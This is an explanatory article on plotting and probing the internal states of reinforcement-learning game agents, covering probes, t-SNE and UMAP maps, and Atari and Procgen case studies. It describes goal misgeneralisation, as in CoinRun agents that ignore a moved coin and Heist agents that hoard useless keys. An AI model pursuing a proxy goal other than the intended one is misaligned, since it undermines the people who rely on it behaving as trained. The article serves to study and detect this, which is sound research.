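# Visualising the internal state of game-playing agents, and what the plots show about their goals

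## Agents, internal states and what is meant by a goal

A game-playing agent is a program that repeatedly receives the current screen of a game and picks an action, until the game is over. Most of the agents in this literature are neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. The network plays a very large number of games, and a training algorithm adjusts its weights so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. No one wrote down the resulting strategy, but researchers can record the numbers the network computes between screen and action, at every step and over many games, and plot them. One reason to do this is to find out what a trained agent is trying to bring about, which its score may not reveal.

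The definitions in this section use a small invented game. A maze contains a key, a locked door and, behind the door, a gem. Taking the gem ends the game and earns 10 points, and nothing else earns points. The game is a simplified version of Heist, one of the sixteen games in the Procgen benchmark. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen to test whether agents cope with levels they have never seen. Heist has locks and keys in up to three colours. It also rewards only stealing the gem, according to *EnvGen* (2024), a paper on training agents in environments that a language model generates.

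### One step of play

A Procgen screen is 64 by 64 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, so the network receives 12,288 numbers at each step. Its early layers are convolutional. Each one slides a set of small filters across the picture and records each filter's response at every position in a separate grid, called a channel. The top left of a channel therefore corresponds roughly to the top left of the screen, so researchers can lay a channel over the game and look at it. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a maze agent with 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million weights. About halfway through the network there are 128 channels of 16 by 16, which makes 32,768 activations for a single screen.

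The later layers reduce all this to two outputs. The actor gives a probability for each available action, say 0.7 for "up" and 0.1 for "left". The critic gives a single number, a forecast of reward. The program draws an action from the actor's probabilities, and the game produces the next screen.

An episode is one run of the game from start to end. The internal state is the full set of activations inside the network at one step, although in practice researchers usually save only a layer or two. The remaining vocabulary is standard in reinforcement learning, and Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, sets most of it out. A policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the rule that gives the probability of action $a$ in situation $s$. The discounted return from step $t$ is the sum of the rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

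$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Cobbe and colleagues set the discount factor $\gamma$ at 0.999. A gem 100 steps away is then worth $10 \times 0.999^{100}$, or about 9.05 points, and a gem 500 steps away about 6.06. The value of a situation is the expected return from it if the agent keeps following its policy, and the critic's output is the agent's estimate of that value. In the key game, the score stays at zero until the last step, but a good critic's estimate should rise gradually until then.

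Some agents also have memory. A feedforward network computes its output at each step from the current screen alone, which is enough when the screen shows everything that matters. Heist, for example, shows the player's keys in the top right corner. Cobbe and colleagues designed the standard Procgen games so that agents without memory do about as well as agents with it, but they also offer harder variants of six games. In the Heist variant, the agent receives only a small patch of the maze around itself, so it needs some way to store the location of a key it passed twenty steps ago. A recurrent network can do this because it carries a list of numbers from each step to the next, and that list is part of its internal state.

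Language models need a slightly different account because they receive the game as text. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, wrote out grid mazes so that each cell took up exactly one token (the unit of text a language model processes) and gave them to GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model. This model's internal state is a list of 2,880 numbers for each token at each layer. It has no channels, so any map of the maze has to be extracted indirectly from those lists.

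### Probes

Researchers usually extract this information with a probe, a small second model trained to predict some fact about the game from the internal state. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the general method. Researchers keep the original model $f$ fixed, record its activations $f_l(x)$ at layer $l$ for many inputs $x$, and train a classifier $g$ to predict a property $z$ from them. For the key game, they might save 10,000 internal states and label each "key held" or "key not held". The labels come from the game program, so they are ground truth. Researchers then train the probe on most of the states and test it on the rest.

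Accuracy, the share of correct answers, can make a probe look better than it is. If the agent holds the key on 80% of steps, a probe that ignores the internal state and always answers "held" is 80% accurate. Many researchers therefore report the area under the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. To compute it, the probe gives each state a score instead of a yes or no, and the experimenter varies the threshold for "held". At each threshold, the curve plots the share of "held" states that the probe catches against the share of "not held" states that it wrongly flags. The area under the curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen "held" state scores higher than a randomly chosen "not held" one. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for random guessing or a probe that always answers "held".

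Belinkov also cautions that probes can extract a fair amount of information even from networks with random weights, so a probe's score means little without a baseline. Belinkov's second caution is that a successful probe shows that the information can be extracted, but doesn't show whether the original model uses it.

### Four things called a goal

Saulières writes, as most textbooks would, that the agent's goal is to maximise its cumulative reward. Here "goal" means the training reward, the signal that the training algorithm was designed to increase. In the key game, it is 10 points for the gem. Because this reward is defined in the game's code, anyone can read it without opening the network. For the same reason, it describes how the agent was trained, which need not match what the agent does now.

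The target is the object or place the agent is heading for at a given moment. It changes during an episode, from the key to the door to the gem, while the training reward stays the same.

A pursued goal is an outcome that the agent's behaviour keeps bringing about when circumstances change. Identifying it takes an experiment, because in the ordinary key game an agent that is after gems and an agent that is after keys make the same opening moves. If the door is removed, the first walks straight to the gem, while the second makes a detour for a key that is now useless. Arghal and colleagues ran nearly the same test on their language model, with a goal square in place of the gem. With the door in place, the model collected the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. Without the door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of the moves that strayed from the best route went towards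 the key. On other grids, which offered two equally short routes with a useless key on one of them, it picked up the key 67.3% of the time. They conjecture that the task in the prompt competes with an association from the model's training, where keys tend to mean progress in a game. The model seems to have a pull towards keys, but one weak enough that it usually ignores the key when fetching it would take extra steps.

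A represented goal is an internal variable that stands for an outcome and steers action towards it. An agent can have a pursued goal without having a represented one. Suppose the network in the key game has learned three reflexes: with no key in the corner of the screen, approach anything key-coloured; with a key there, approach anything door-coloured; with the door open, approach anything gem-coloured. That agent takes the gem in every maze, but no variable inside it need stand for the gem while it is fetching the key. Conversely, a probe might find the gem's location in the internal state of an agent whose actions do not depend on that information. Mini and colleagues use "internal goal representations" to mean something in their maze agent that both stands for a location and affects where the agent goes.

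At one step, the agent is three squares from the key and walking towards it. The training reward is for the gem and the target is the key. The pursued goal could be either one, and the internal state may or may not contain a variable that represents it. The claim that "the plot reveals the agent's goal" could therefore refer to the training reward, the target, the pursued goal or the internal variable.

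### Goal misgeneralisation and the CoinRun agent

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, observed the distinction between training reward and pursued goal in an agent trained on CoinRun. In this Procgen platform game, the player starts on the left, dodges enemies and pits, and collects a coin for a reward of 10. During training, the coin was always at the far right, against a wall. The agent trained on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps and learned to play them well. When the experimenters then moved the coin to random places, the agent still ran and dodged competently, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level.

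They called this goal misgeneralisation: competent pursuit, in new situations, of something other than what the training reward was meant to teach. The contrast is with an agent that simply falls apart on unfamiliar levels. To make "competent pursuit" precise they compared two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$, the record of situations and actions in an episode. One supposes that the agent is optimising some reward function $R$, the other that it is a mere "device" $d$, a fixed rule from observations to actions:

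$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

where $\eta$ is the prior weight on each candidate. An agent misgeneralises its goal if its reward in the new environment is low and yet $p_{\text{agt}}$ exceeds $p_{\text{dev}}$ on average. On a 20 by 20 grid, with artificial trajectories, this worked as intended. Paths that led reliably to the goal's old location came out as goal-directed with probability 0.9999, and paths that mostly wandered at random with probability 0.07. The sums quickly become intractable in bigger games, as Langosco and colleagues acknowledge, so for CoinRun itself they proposed a plausible objective ("move right") and tested it against a rival.

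To test the rival explanation, that the agent had learned to "move to the wall", the experimenters made the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. Yet the critic's value estimates were highest just before the wall, and across 950 images the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. Although the actor and critic share most of one network and were trained on the same reward, they had learned different proxies for it.

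How often an agent gets the coin is a poor guide to its goal, because it can bump into the coin on its way somewhere else. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, a standard agent collected the coin in 59.13% of test levels, only slightly more than the baseline agent's 55.50%. More varied training helps. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when just 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper by Rohin Shah and colleagues, replicated the original failure and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level in training was enough for the agent to cope with coins anywhere.

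Langosco and colleagues also adapted Heist into something close to the key game. The agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the experimenters reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to gather every key before opening the last chest, though it needed only half of them. It sometimes got stuck trying to collect the keys displayed in its own inventory.

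Later work has examined which goal an agent will end up with. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) generalises the CoinRun case in a lemma, which states that training in an environment ambiguous between goals may produce goal misgeneralisation. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 maze agents to reach objects of a given colour and shape, some on one object and some on two in succession, and then had each agent choose between pairs of objects. A single score per object predicted which of the two the agent would reach more often in 89.73% of held-out pairs. Agents trained in two stages kept preferences from the first stage after the second. Shape tended to influence choices more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in a different maze, where an agent trained on a yellow line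 chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. It would therefore be unwise to predict an agent's goal from a general rule about which features matter most.

All these results came from changing the game and watching the agent. This method requires the experimenter to know what to change, which is a reason to look inside the agent as well. In the original CoinRun levels the coin and the wall are always together, so watching the agent there cannot show which one it is pursuing, and somebody had to think of moving the coin. Mini and colleagues say they study a model's internal objectives because a model can appear to have the intended goal and then competently pursue another once people deploy it, so knowing those objectives should help predict what it will do in untried situations. Arghal and colleagues add that failure is ambiguous too, since an agent may miss its goal through lack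 of skill.

Inspecting an agent's policy can sometimes reveal what it has learned. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), a thesis, describes an agent whose policy is a decision tree short enough to read. The agent's task was to avoid lava and reach a goal square, and the tree showed that it had learned a policy that solved only the training layout. Tests confirmed this, as the agent got stuck when the goal and lava were moved. The thesis classes this as goal misgeneralisation, though by Langosco and colleagues' definition getting stuck is arguably a failure of capability. A convolutional network with millions of weights has no such tree to read, so researchers draw plots, mainly of the following kinds.

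| Kind of plot | What it draws | Question it can answer | In the key game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | One point per recorded internal state, with similar states close together, using a method such as t-SNE | Which situations produce similar internal states? | Do states before and after taking the key form separate groups? |
| Trace over time | One number, such as the value estimate, at each step of an episode | When does a signal change, and what happens in the game at that moment? | Does the value estimate jump at the key, at the door or only near the gem? |
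| Marking on the screen | Colours or arrows on top of the game picture | Which parts of the screen affect the output, and which way would the agent move from each square? | Does the door affect the choice of action before the agent has the key? |
| Decoded map | A probe's answers, laid out on the game's own grid | Which locations, targets or coming moves can a probe recover from the internal state? | Can a probe find the gem's location while the agent is still fetching the key? |

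## Recording play and choosing the episodes

The claim being tested determines most of what to record. Suppose the claim is that the agent in the key game keeps track of the gem while it is still fetching the key. The relevant steps are those before the agent takes the key, and the relevant game facts are the positions of the gem, the key and the agent. The key's position matters because a level generator may tend to put the key and gem far apart, and a probe could then guess the gem's position from the key's. The recorded activations should come from a layer well before the output, so that later layers could still use the information. Testing a different claim, such as that the agent expects more reward once the door is open, requires only the critic's output and the state of the door, but at every step of the episode.

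Saving everything is possible but takes a lot of storage. At four bytes per activation, 10,000 steps of the one layer that Mini and colleagues studied take up 1.3 gigabytes, and their network has many more layers. Most researchers therefore pick a layer or two in advance, and the choice affects what they can find.

### What each layer can miss

The last hidden layer is the traditional choice. Zahavy, Ben Zrihem and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, recorded it at 120,000 game states for each of three Atari games. Their agents were deep Q-networks (DQNs), which output an estimated return for each action instead of action probabilities. In a feedforward network like this one, everything that influences the choice of action passes through the last hidden layer, so it is a sensible place to look for situations the agent treats alike. But by that layer the network may have discarded information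 that does not affect the next move. If a probe cannot find the gem's location there while the agent is fetching the key, an earlier layer may still contain it. The last hidden layer also has no spatial arrangement, so it cannot be overlaid on the screen.

Mini and colleagues looked through the 128 channels of one layer in their maze agent, whose target is a piece of cheese, and judged by eye that 11 of them track the cheese. They later concluded that the network has other cheese-tracking circuits that this search had missed.

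If the agent has memory, the current screen alone doesn't determine its internal state, so the researcher has to record what the network carries forward. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, did this for an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing four boxes onto four targets in an 8 by 8 grid. The agent runs through its three recurrent layers three times before each move, and each pass is called a "tick". They saved the memory of each layer after the third tick, as 32 channels of 8 by 8. Recording only the last tick leaves out how the state changed during the first two. They also trained baseline probes on the raw observation, to check that their main probes were detecting something the agent had computed rather than computing it themselves from the board.

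With a language model, the researcher also has to choose which tokens to record. Arghal and colleagues recorded three tokens just before the model began to reason about its move and three just after it had finished, at layers 7, 15 and 23. A probe for the contents of each grid square was 75% accurate before reasoning and 60% after, while a probe for the next move improved from 41.5% to 66.5%. For runs of five moves or more, the earlier tokens also gave better predictions, although the probe got all five moves right only 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. A researcher who recorded only the later tokens could therefore underestimate how well the model had mapped the maze.

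### Labels from the game program

In a grid game that researchers wrote themselves, ground-truth labels are trivial to get, since the program already has a variable for whether the player holds the key. Labels are harder to get for commercial games. An Atari 2600 has 128 bytes of working memory, and the standard emulator lets researchers read all of them at every step, but doesn't identify what each byte means. Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019) worked this out in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, using commented disassemblies, which are listings of a game's machine code with notes on what each part does. They labelled 308 variables in 22 games. Pong has six: one coordinate for each paddle, two coordinates for the ball and two variables for the score.

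The list limits what researchers can look for. For the game Hero, it has eight variables, and none of them gives the position of anything except the player. Colouring a plot of a Hero agent with these labels therefore cannot show that the network tracks an enemy, even if it clearly does. Anand and colleagues also dropped variables that hardly vary in the recorded frames. This is reasonable for a benchmark, but it could remove the rare event that a claim about goals concerns.

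When no variable records a feature of play, researchers have to define it themselves. Zahavy and colleagues wanted to know when their Breakout agent had dug a tunnel through the wall of bricks, so they checked for at least one clear column as an approximation. They found such hand-made features very powerful but complained about the manual work.

Labelling a recording with what the agent will do later requires the whole episode. Bush and colleagues labelled each square of the Sokoban board with the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, or "never" if it would not do so again. They could assign "never" only once the episode was over. The labels also change as the agent moves, because each one refers only to future pushes.

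### Play that never separates two targets

If researchers collect internal states by letting the trained agent play, the agent's policy determines which states they sample. In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, shoots enemies, picks up divers, and earns a large bonus for surfacing with six of them. The agent that Zahavy and colleagues recorded never explored the bottom of the screen and never collected more than two divers. Their 120,000 states therefore don't show how the network would respond to carrying six divers.

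Adding random actions makes the recorded play a little more varied. Anand and colleagues collected data from eight differently initialised copies of the game and replaced the agent's action with a random one 20% of the time. Random actions move the agent around the area near its usual routes, but they are unlikely to produce the sequence of moves needed to rescue six divers.

More data of the same kind will not help distinguish two candidate targets that always change together. Even a game as simple as Pong comes close to this. The opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so the two are at nearly the same height most of the time, and probes for their heights would get nearly the same labels and scores. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, hid the opponent while leaving it active, and an agent that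 had been scoring well failed even to catch the ball. It had apparently been using the opponent's paddle to work out where to go.

One way to avoid this is to record matched episodes, in which the experimenter swaps or moves a single object and leaves the rest alone. Mini and colleagues recorded the same maze several times, moving only the cheese, so any difference between the internal states at the first step must come from the cheese. In Heist, the experimenter can put a key or a gem at the end of the same corridor. Once the agent acts differently in the two versions, the recordings also differ in where the agent is standing, so for a comparison over many steps it is better to play the same sequence of actions in both.

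Arghal and colleagues studied their model's tendency to go towards useless keys by collecting 100 pairs of runs, where the two grids in each pair were identical except that one had no key. The model reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key and 75.5% without it. The routes in a pair overlapped by 65.6% on average (the shared part divided by everything in either route), which they interpreted as a substantial effect of the key. But the model doesn't always make the same move in the same situation, so two runs on the same grid would also differ somewhat, and the right comparison is the overlap between such runs.

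Another option is to change the game so that things that usually occur together no longer do, as Langosco and colleagues did when they moved the coin in CoinRun. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls a level "distinguishing" if two candidate goals lead to different behaviour in it. Its example resembles the game of keys and chests that Langosco and colleagues made from Heist. An agent that wants only chests and one that also wants keys behave differently in most levels with 10 keys and 3 chests. In most levels with 3 keys and 10 chests they behave nearly the same, because both need every key to open chests. These counts are only a rough guide, since the agent may not be able to reach every object. Even so, counting the distinguishing levels in a recording takes only minutes, and if there are none, plots of that recording can't show which of the two goals the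 agent has.

*An Atari Model Zoo* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) noted that altering the dynamics of Atari games was difficult without learning 6502 assembly code. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) gets around this by overwriting the game's memory as it runs. Its altered Pong resets the opponent's paddle to its previous height whenever the byte for the ball's horizontal speed shows that the ball is moving towards the agent, so the paddle stands still. The paper's collection, HackAtari, has 224 such variations over 33 games. Researchers can use the altered Pong to check whether a probe of the agent's internal state detects the ball's height. They can train the probe on ordinary play, then test it on frames where the ball and opponent are at different heights. If its outputs follow the opponent's height,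 the probe had not learned to detect the ball's.

A drawback of altered games is that the agent did not train on them. Most of Blüml and colleagues' variations make the game easier or leave it about as hard, and they ran a study with 128 people to check that humans cope, but every type of agent they tested scored significantly lower. A static paddle does not hinder a person, but it may put the network into internal states that it never reaches in normal play, so a plot from the altered game is best compared with one from the original.

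The episodes should also contain places where the agent must choose, because objects it picks up in passing, like the coins in *CoinRun*, are weak evidence of its goal. A fork with the key on one side and the gem on the other is more informative, and Mini and colleagues analysed their maze agent at such "decision squares". The steps just before the fork are especially worth recording, because the agent's moves do not yet show where it is going.

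### How much 10,000 frames are worth

Consecutive frames of a game are nearly identical, and so are the internal states they produce. A researcher with 10,000 frames therefore has much less evidence than the number suggests. Suppose the quantity of interest is the average value estimate, that the correlation between one step and the next is $r = 0.95$, and that the correlation between frames $k$ steps apart is $r^k$. For a large number of frames $n$, the variance of the average is then approximately

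$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} r^k\right) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\cdot\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single frame's estimate. Independent frames would give $\sigma^2/n$. The number of independent frames that would fix the average equally well is therefore

$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1-r}{1+r} = 10{,}000 \times \frac{0.05}{1.95} \approx 256$$

If the value estimates have a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error of their average is 0.125 points, not the 0.02 that 10,000 independent frames would give. Saving fewer frames loses little precision. By the same formula, keeping every tenth frame leaves 1,000 frames with a correlation of $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$, equivalent to about 251 independent ones. The disk space is usually better used for more episodes.

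Even this figure is too high for anything that stays fixed during an episode. If the 10,000 frames come from 20 episodes of the key game, they contain only 20 gem locations, however long the episodes last.

Researchers should therefore assign whole episodes, rather than single frames, to a probe's training and test sets. If someone shuffles the 10,000 frames and holds out 20% of them, about 96% of the test frames will have at least one immediate neighbour in the training set. The probe can then learn to recognise each of the 20 mazes from its walls and memorise where the gem was, without finding the gem in the internal state. Its test accuracy will be excellent, but it will fail on a new maze. Anand and colleagues removed duplicate frames between their training and test sets. This is a useful precaution, but it would not solve the problem alone, because neighbouring frames are rarely exact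 copies.

Splitting the data by episode solves this problem, provided the same level does not appear in two episodes. Bush and colleagues trained their probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 from a separate set of levels. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) took 200 yes-or-no labels from the engine of a Capture the Flag game. They had 4.5 million recorded situations and still split them by episode. Such and colleagues trained a classifier to tell from a single frame which algorithm had produced the player. They describe their test set only as 20% of the frames. If frames from the same run ended up in both the training and test sets, the classifier's score is probably too high.

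### Shared agents and what to store

Training the agents is the most computationally demanding step, so Such and colleagues tried to do it once for everybody with the Atari Model Zoo, which provides agents for 55 games from seven learning algorithms. They ran five of the algorithms themselves, training each at least three times per game from different random starting weights. They saved copies of these networks after set numbers of training hours and game frames, and also at human-level score where the agent reached it, so that others can compare algorithms at equal skill. The agents for the other two algorithms, DQN and a stronger variant called Rainbow, came from an earlier release and are available only in their final versions.

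The zoo also includes untrained networks, which provide the random-weight baseline needed to address Belinkov's caution about probes. Each frozen network has a 2,500-step recording of the screens, the hidden-layer activations and the game's memory. Because the game's memory is recorded, researchers can add labels for new questions years later without running the agent again. The recordings are short, though. At a step-to-step correlation of 0.95, 2,500 steps are equivalent to about 64 independent frames. All the networks are feedforward, so the zoo can't be used to study agents' memory.

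Someone who wants to redo a plot from a new recording will need the following:

- the network's weights at the plotted checkpoint, some earlier checkpoints and the untrained network, with the random seed of each training run;
- the seed of every level, which is enough to rebuild it in a game like CoinRun, where, according to *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), each level follows deterministically from its seed;
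- the seed for drawing actions and any randomness in the game itself (Blüml and colleagues, for instance, report a 0.25 probability that the emulator repeats the previous action);
- the screens, actions, rewards and value estimates at every step, with an episode number and a step number;
- the activations, with the exact layer and, where it applies, the tick or token;
- the game's memory or full state, and the code that turns it into labels;
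- the list of episodes in the training set and the test set, and the reason for leaving any out.

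## Two-dimensional maps of internal states

If a researcher records a layer's 512 activations at 10,000 steps, each step is a point in a 512-dimensional space. People can't view that space directly, so researchers draw a two-dimensional embedding, with one dot for each recorded state. A flat picture can't preserve all the distances between thousands of points. Each method preserves some at the expense of others, and it is easy to draw conclusions from distances that the method didn't preserve.

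Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in this space along which the recorded states vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. A PCA map plots each state's position along the first two of these directions, called components. Two states that are far apart on the map are at least that far apart in the original space, but states that land on the same spot may be quite different. If the agent's position in the maze causes most of the variation, the first two components will mostly show position. States with and without the key may then overlap, even if the tenth component separates them perfectly.

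### How t-SNE arranges the dots

t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) gives up on distances in general and tries to keep each point's nearest neighbours close to it. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, set out the algorithm before proving several results about its failures. It first converts the distances from each state $x_i$ to all the others into probabilities:

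$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\|x_i - x_j\|^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(-\|x_i - x_k\|^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}$$

The width $\sigma_i$ determines how quickly the probability falls with distance. For example, if there are only three other states, at distances 1, 2 and 4, and the width is 1, the exponentials are 0.607, 0.135 and 0.0003, which add up to 0.742. Dividing each by this sum gives probabilities of about 0.817, 0.182 and 0.0005, so the farthest state hardly counts as a neighbour.

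Users don't choose the widths. They choose a perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours that each point should have:

$$\text{perplexity}_i = 2^{H_i}, \qquad H_i = -\sum_j p_{j|i} \log_2 p_{j|i}$$

In the example, $H_i$ is about 0.69 and the perplexity about 1.6. With a width of 2, the probabilities become 0.543, 0.373 and 0.083, and the perplexity rises to about 2.5. The algorithm adjusts the width separately for each point so that every point has the requested perplexity. A state whose neighbours are at distances 10, 20 and 40 therefore gets a width ten times as large and exactly the same probabilities as the state in the example. After this step, the algorithm no longer has any information about which groups were tight and which were loose.

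It then averages the two directions, so that each pair of states has a single similarity, and all the similarities add up to 1:

$$P_{ij} = \frac{p_{j|i} + p_{i|j}}{2n}$$

where $n$ is the number of states. The dots $y_i$ on the map have similarities too, but these follow a different curve, based on Student's t-distribution:

$$Q_{ij} = \frac{(1 + \|y_i - y_j\|^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k \neq l} (1 + \|y_k - y_l\|^2)^{-1}}$$

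This curve falls much more slowly with distance, so dots have to move much farther apart before their similarity becomes small. Without some correction like this, a point's moderately distant neighbours would crowd into the middle, because a plane has too little room to place them all at the right distance. The last column below shows where the three neighbours would have to go to keep the ratios between their probabilities if the nearest one stayed at distance 1.

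| Original distance | Exponential | Probability | Distance on the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.607 | 0.817 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.135 | 0.182 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 0.0003 | 0.0005 | 60 |

In a real map, each dot's position depends on thousands of others, so the stretching is rarely this extreme. Still, the calculation explains why t-SNE maps tend to have wide empty gaps.

Finally, the algorithm moves the dots to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly the map's similarities match the original ones:

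$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{i \neq j} P_{ij} \log \frac{P_{ij}}{Q_{ij}}$$

Each term is multiplied by $P_{ij}$, so pairs that were close in the original space dominate the total. Separating two near neighbours raises the total a lot, while getting the distance between two remote groups wrong barely changes it. The algorithm starts from an initial arrangement and makes small improvements until none is left. It can usually stop at many different arrangements, so two runs on the same data can produce different maps.

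UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) is the main alternative to t-SNE. It first links each point to a fixed number of nearest neighbours, with stronger links to closer ones. t-SNE scales its similarities so that they add up to 1 over all pairs, whereas UMAP scores each pair separately. UMAP penalises maps that place linked points far apart or unlinked points close together. By default it uses 15 neighbours and a minimum distance of 0.1, which limits how tightly the dots can pack. *VISITOR* (Metz, Bykovets and colleagues, 2023), a paper on a tool for exploring agents' play, reports that UMAP generally worked better than PCA or t-SNE because it balanced local detail with the overall layout.

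### Breakout, Seaquest and Pacman

Mnih and colleagues, who introduced the DQN, applied t-SNE to its activations in 2015, and Zahavy and colleagues extended the idea to describe an agent's policy. For each game, they recorded the 512 activations of the last hidden layer in 120,000 states. They reduced these to 50 principal components and ran a fast approximation of t-SNE with a perplexity of 30. Then they coloured the dots by value estimate, by time and by hand-made features such as the position of the ball, and clicked on individual dots to see the corresponding screens. They also drew three-dimensional versions with arrows from each state to the next. They interpreted the clusters by eye.

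In Breakout, the agent bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. A good strategy is to dig a tunnel through one side of the wall, so that the ball gets above the bricks and knocks out many of them with little risk of being lost. Zahavy and colleagues found three clusters in which the agent was digging the left tunnel. In one the ball was heading for the tunnel, in another it was on the right of the screen, and in the third it was bouncing back after hitting bricks. Once the agent entered these clusters, it stayed in them until the tunnel was finished. The value estimate rose as the bricks in the tunnel disappeared, and it peaked when the tunnel was open. After that, the agent moved to a different set of clusters, and in the three-dimensional map all of these moves passed through a single point.

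This is good evidence that the agent regularly digs a tunnel and that its internal states change when it finishes. The smooth colouring by value is partly expected, because a DQN computes its outputs directly from the last hidden layer, so states with very different value estimates must also have different activations there. A bug in the emulator sometimes lets the ball through before the tunnel is complete. More surprisingly, the states where this happened formed their own cluster, with value estimates as high as those of the other tunnel clusters. Zahavy and colleagues took this as a sign that the representation reflects how the game works as well as the pixels.

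The Seaquest map is harder to interpret. It separates states by oxygen level and by whether the submarine is carrying a diver. But the value estimates depended mostly on the remaining oxygen and the number of enemies, and neither a diver in the water nor one on board raised them, so the separation doesn't show that collecting divers was one of the agent's goals. The agent also shot at divers, and saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect an output, suggested that it sometimes mistook them for enemies.

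The rules of the game better explain the diver clusters. A submarine that surfaces with a diver on board refills its oxygen, but one that surfaces without a diver loses a life. When the agent had a diver, it kept shooting until its oxygen was critically low and then went up to refill. Without one, it rose almost to the surface and stayed there, still shooting. Distinguishing the two situations is useful for deciding when to surface, so a cluster can depend on an object that the agent isn't trying to get.

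The Pacman agent visited the four corners of the maze in a regular order to collect bonus bricks, and the clusters followed that order. In one cluster it was heading for the bottom-left corner, and in a later one for the top-right. The states in each cluster also had a similar pattern of remaining bricks and a similar agent position. On a fixed route these always change along with the target, so the clusters don't show that the network represents the target itself. Another cluster contained the states in which a bonus box worth 100 points was visible. The value estimate there was low, so here too the network distinguished a situation without predicting the reward it offered.

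### From clusters to a graph of transitions

Interpreting a map by eye takes patience and experience. Ben Zrihem, Zahavy and Mannor (2016), in *Visualizing Dynamics*, automated the process for Breakout and Pacman. They described each of 120,000 states by its two t-SNE coordinates and its value estimate, then sorted the states into 20 clusters. Their clustering algorithm also used the states just before and after each one, to help keep consecutive steps together. They then counted how often play moved between clusters and drew an arrow on the map for each common transition.

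To choose between runs of the clustering algorithm, they used the entropy of the transitions:

$$e = -\sum_i |C_i| \sum_j P_{i,j} \log P_{i,j}$$

where $|C_i|$ is the number of states in cluster $i$ and $P_{i,j}$ (unrelated to the similarities above) is the share of steps from cluster $i$ that lead to cluster $j$. With logarithms to base 2, a cluster from which every step leads to the same place adds nothing, while one whose steps lead equally often to four clusters adds 2 bits per state. They kept the run with the lowest entropy. In Breakout, one of the resulting clusters had a single main exit and corresponded to digging the left tunnel. Others had many exits, and the average screen in them was a blur.

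Ben Zrihem and colleagues conclude that the agent breaks the game into "sub-problems" and learns a skill for each. They suggest using this to detect sub-goals automatically, but leave that for future work. The graph is a useful summary of what the agent usually does next, but it is weaker evidence of how the network organises the game, because the method tends to produce this kind of structure. The clustering algorithm keeps consecutive steps together, the selection rule is biased towards predictable transitions, and successive Atari frames are nearly identical, so the graph would probably have few arrows even if the network had learned nothing about sub-problems.

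A chain of clusters does not imply that the agent represents a chain of goals. The agent with three reflexes in the key game would produce a tidy graph, from "no key" to "key in hand" to "door open", even if nothing inside it represented the gem until the end.

### The Capture the Flag agent

In Capture the Flag, each team tries to carry the other's flag back to its own base. If an opponent tags the carrier, the flag drops and becomes "stray", and the carrier reappears at its own base after a delay. Jaderberg and colleagues trained recurrent agents on this game in a three-dimensional world with a new map for every match. They took 200 labels from the game engine by asking 40 yes-or-no questions, such as "Do I have the flag?", about each of five moments, from 20 frames before the current one to 20 frames after it.

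In a t-SNE map of the agent's recurrent state, coloured by combinations of these facts, the dots clustered by flag status, whether the agent was waiting to reappear, and room type. The map of a weaker agent, trained by playing against itself, had much less coherent clusters, especially for who held which flag. Probes also detected that both flags were stray better in the main agent, with an area under the ROC curve of 91%, compared with 70% for the weaker one.

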